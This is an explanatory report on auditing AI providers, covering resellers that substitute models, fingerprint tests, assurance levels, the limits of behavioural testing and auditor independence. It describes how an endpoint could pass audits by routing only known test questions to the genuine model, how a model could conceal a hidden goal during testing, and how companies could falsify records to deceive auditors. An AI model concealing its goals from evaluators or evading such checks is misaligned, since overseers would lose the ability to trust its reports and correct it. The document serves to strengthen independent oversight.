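Auditors have good reason to investigate unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sell unofficial access to restricted models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed. Some gave answers that scored nearly twice as harmful as the official model's, while others scored lower, so safety researchers using them could publish misleading results about a model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint test is evidence of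 substitution but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes once may fail later. At one gateway that Lin and colleagues tested, only 13% of the answers sold as GPT-5 resembled GPT-5's, compared with 97% of answers from the official API.

A reseller that recognises an auditor's questions could send only those to the genuine model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools. It passed the test on questions used in its training but failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some questions secret and replace them often. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only which model answered, not whether a safety classifier had been run on the request.

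### Four levels of assurance

An outsider can run these model tests for a few dollars, but matching requests with safeguard records requires the provider's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors routinely get this kind of access to the leading AI companies. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor can see and how far they have to trust the company.

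| Level | Duration | Access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with classifiers on or off, and some documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews, some of the model's internals | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
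| 3. High | Several years | All models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They also want certificates to lapse when a company makes an important change. Under that rule, a software update that reconnected Larkspur's contractors directly to the model would suspend its certificate until an auditor checked the update.

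A level 1 audit could easily have missed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor route, because an auditor would have tested the model through an API and read documents that didn't mention the gap. A level 2 audit would have found it only if the auditor's sample included the contractors' platforms. On this scale, auditors first get the authority to look everywhere at level 3.

An auditor could check completeness at level 2, because listing the traffic paths and matching the requests doesn't require access to the model's weights or years of monitoring. This would be a sensible addition because it could find gaps that nobody is trying to hide, such as Anthropic's forgotten setting. A company determined to deceive its auditor could also falsify the bills and network records, and detecting that would still require level 3 or 4.

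### What tests of behaviour can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators increasingly expect evidence that tests of a model's behaviour can't supply. A regulator might want evidence that a model has no hidden goal. But a model that concealed its goal during testing would give the same answers as a model that had none, so passing more tests wouldn't settle the question.

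Researchers compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access needed to verify the claims in them with the access outside evaluators usually get. Each of the seven they examined most closely had at least one kind of claim that outsiders could not verify. Of these, California's SB 53 had the widest gap between the access needed and the access usually given. These ratings depend on judgement, because the researchers had to infer how much access each law's evidence would require.

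Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for many other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a dangerous ability. Even a thousand failed break-ins wouldn't prove that a model can't hack, since one success would show that it can. For claims about hidden goals, they want companies to let outside evaluators study the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The detectors needed access that independent evaluators rarely have, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

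An auditor can determine whether a classifier processed a request much more easily than whether a model has a hidden goal, because the first can be checked in ordinary software and its records without understanding how the model works internally. But an auditor who has only the public interface can't rule out that requests reach the model unfiltered by another route.

### Cost, confidentiality and independence

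Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Test requests cost very little by comparison. Most of the cost of matching requests would probably be staff time, especially if a company's systems don't share identifiers. A company that adds a common identifier to its billing and classifier records could repeat the match every day at little extra cost.

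Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors take away. A complete list of unfiltered routes would help an attacker, and even records without prompts can reveal which customers are busy and when. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, give the board the full report, and publish a summary. They also want test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. They think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds records without a good reason.

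Independence is harder to arrange, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still soften a report to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, requiring waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and looking for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company. Auditors in other fields often aim to get no more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. That may be hard in frontier AI, which has few clients. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal's costs and standards therefore deserve close examination, though people who do this work are also well placed to know what access it takes.

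### The auditor as another exception

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to switch off safety classifiers at level 1 and remove every safeguard at level 2. This is useful for testing, but it also gives an outside company unfiltered access to the model, and thieves could steal that company's keys. Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown that testing a model without safeguards can harm outsiders.

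The auditor's account belongs on the list of exceptions, and someone other than the auditor should check it. The provider can restrict the account to a secured machine, log every request and set an end date. The auditor should use separate, ordinary accounts to test whether the filters work, because requests from a special account may be processed differently from customers' requests, and the provider could treat them more carefully. When the audit ends, someone on the provider's staff should send the test phrase from the auditor's old account and confirm that the system rejects it.
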